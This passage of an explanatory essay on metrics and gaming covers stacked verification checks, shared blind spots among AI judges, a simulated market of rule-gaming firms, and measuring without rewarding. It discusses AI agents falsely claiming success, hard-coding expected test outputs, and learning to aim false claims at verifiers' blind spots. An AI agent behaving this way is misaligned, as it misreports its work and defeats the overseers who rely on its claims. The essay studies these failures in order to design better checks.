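Three independent checks that each catch 60 per cent of false claims together let through 6.4 per cent of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). A single check would have to catch 93.6 per cent to do as well. Using three checks also raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims, the three together will flag about 14 per cent.

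*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses this product as an upper limit on the share of an AI agent's claimed successes that are false. That is too strong, because the product limits only how many false claims escape detection. If 90 of an agent's 100 claims are false, about six of them will be accepted along with the ten true ones, so more than a third of the accepted claims will be false.

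Extra checks can also reduce the number of false claims, if agents respond to penalties. With one check that catches 60 per cent of false claims, the penalty must be at least two thirds of the gain from cheating successfully to remove the incentive to cheat. With three such checks, a penalty of 7 per cent of the gain is enough.

### Shared blind spots

The calculation fails if the checks miss the same false claims. Suppose no check can recognise 20 per cent of false claims, and each check catches 75 per cent of the rest. Each check still catches 60 per cent overall, so a designer who tested them one at a time would see no difference.

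| Number of checks | False claims that escape, independent checks | False claims that escape, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% |

More checks can't reduce the figure below 20 per cent. The figure can also rise, because an agent that learns which claims get through will make more of that kind. If all its false claims fall in the blind spot, none will be caught. Su acknowledges that agents may adapt to verification but leaves this out of the model. Manheim gives the example of a school that adds tests in more subjects when its students are cheating on tests. The new tests take up lesson time and do nothing about the cheating.

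AI judges seem to share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agents' claims, the study covered more than 350 models and found that two models agreed about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

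Shared errors weaken the case for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel, because weaker judges that tended to repeat one another's errors diluted its vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests for cases where judges are likely to miss the same false claims, and sends the judges' riskier approvals to be checked against evidence.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence. For a coding agent, unseen tests can catch a program that just returns the expected outputs, and another programmer may notice that working code would be impossible to maintain. Human judgement also has blind spots. Manheim notes that people may flatter their reviewers or try to look productive, and that colleagues competing for the same bonus may undermine each other. Reviews also take time away from the work itself.

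### A simulation of firms that learn to game rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) combines two of these ideas, random audits and a second measure, in a simulated market. In each run, which lasts 240 periods, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They learn from their profits by trial and error and copy successful competitors. The regulator sets a legal limit on risky conduct and audits firms using an imperfect signal of how close they are to that limit.

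The study compares five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each. The anti-gaming rules make audits partly random and add a separate check on the harm that firms appear to cause, without increasing the expected number of audits. The results are averages over the last 30 per cent of each run.

| Rules | Harm to consumers | Firms just inside the limit | Firms using edge strategies | Firms shifting to loopholes |
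|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.175 | 36.7% | 83.0% | 14.5% |
| Precise and fixed | 0.202 | 41.1% | 86.8% | 11.4% |
| Precise and regularly updated | 0.194 | 40.9% | 84.3% | 12.2% |
| Precise, with a regulator that learns | 0.183 | 38.2% | 81.0% | 13.3% |
| Precise, with anti-gaming measures | 0.177 | 38.0% | 80.2% | 12.6% |

Compared with precise, fixed rules, the anti-gaming rules reduced harm by about 12 per cent and the share of firms just inside the limit by about 3 percentage points. But four in five firms still used edge strategies, and slightly more firms shifted to loopholes, which meet the wording of a rule while keeping the profitable risk.

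Almost all the reduction in harm came from the check on outcomes. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Doing more audits without the check or the randomness left harm at 0.196. Randomness made it harder for firms to aim at the limit, but the outcome check measured something closer to the goal.

Vague rules limited harm about as well as the anti-gaming rules, perhaps because vagueness works like secrecy. But this result partly reflects the model's assumptions that precise rules make profitable strategies easier to copy and loopholes more harmful. All the numbers are invented, and the study doesn't estimate how real firms behave. It does show that gaming can persist in a weaker form even when the rules against it work.

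### Measuring without rewarding

When gaming does more harm than the metric does good, Manheim recommends abandoning the metric. In the earlier example of a teacher with two tasks, a large bonus for test preparation left students worse off than no bonus. Gaming alone doesn't justify dropping a metric, though. Hospitals gamed England's four-hour target, yet the target appears to have saved lives. The designer has to compare results with and without the metric.

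An organisation can stop using a metric as a target and still measure it. A company could stop paying bonuses for a performance score but still use it to find employees who are doing well and ask them to help those who are struggling. Employees would then have less reason to inflate the score. Manheim also cites research on civil services that found giving staff more autonomy worked better than monitoring them closely.

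Such a measure can still become a target later. England introduced a phonics check for Year 1 pupils, aged five or six, to identify those at risk of falling behind in reading. It soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.
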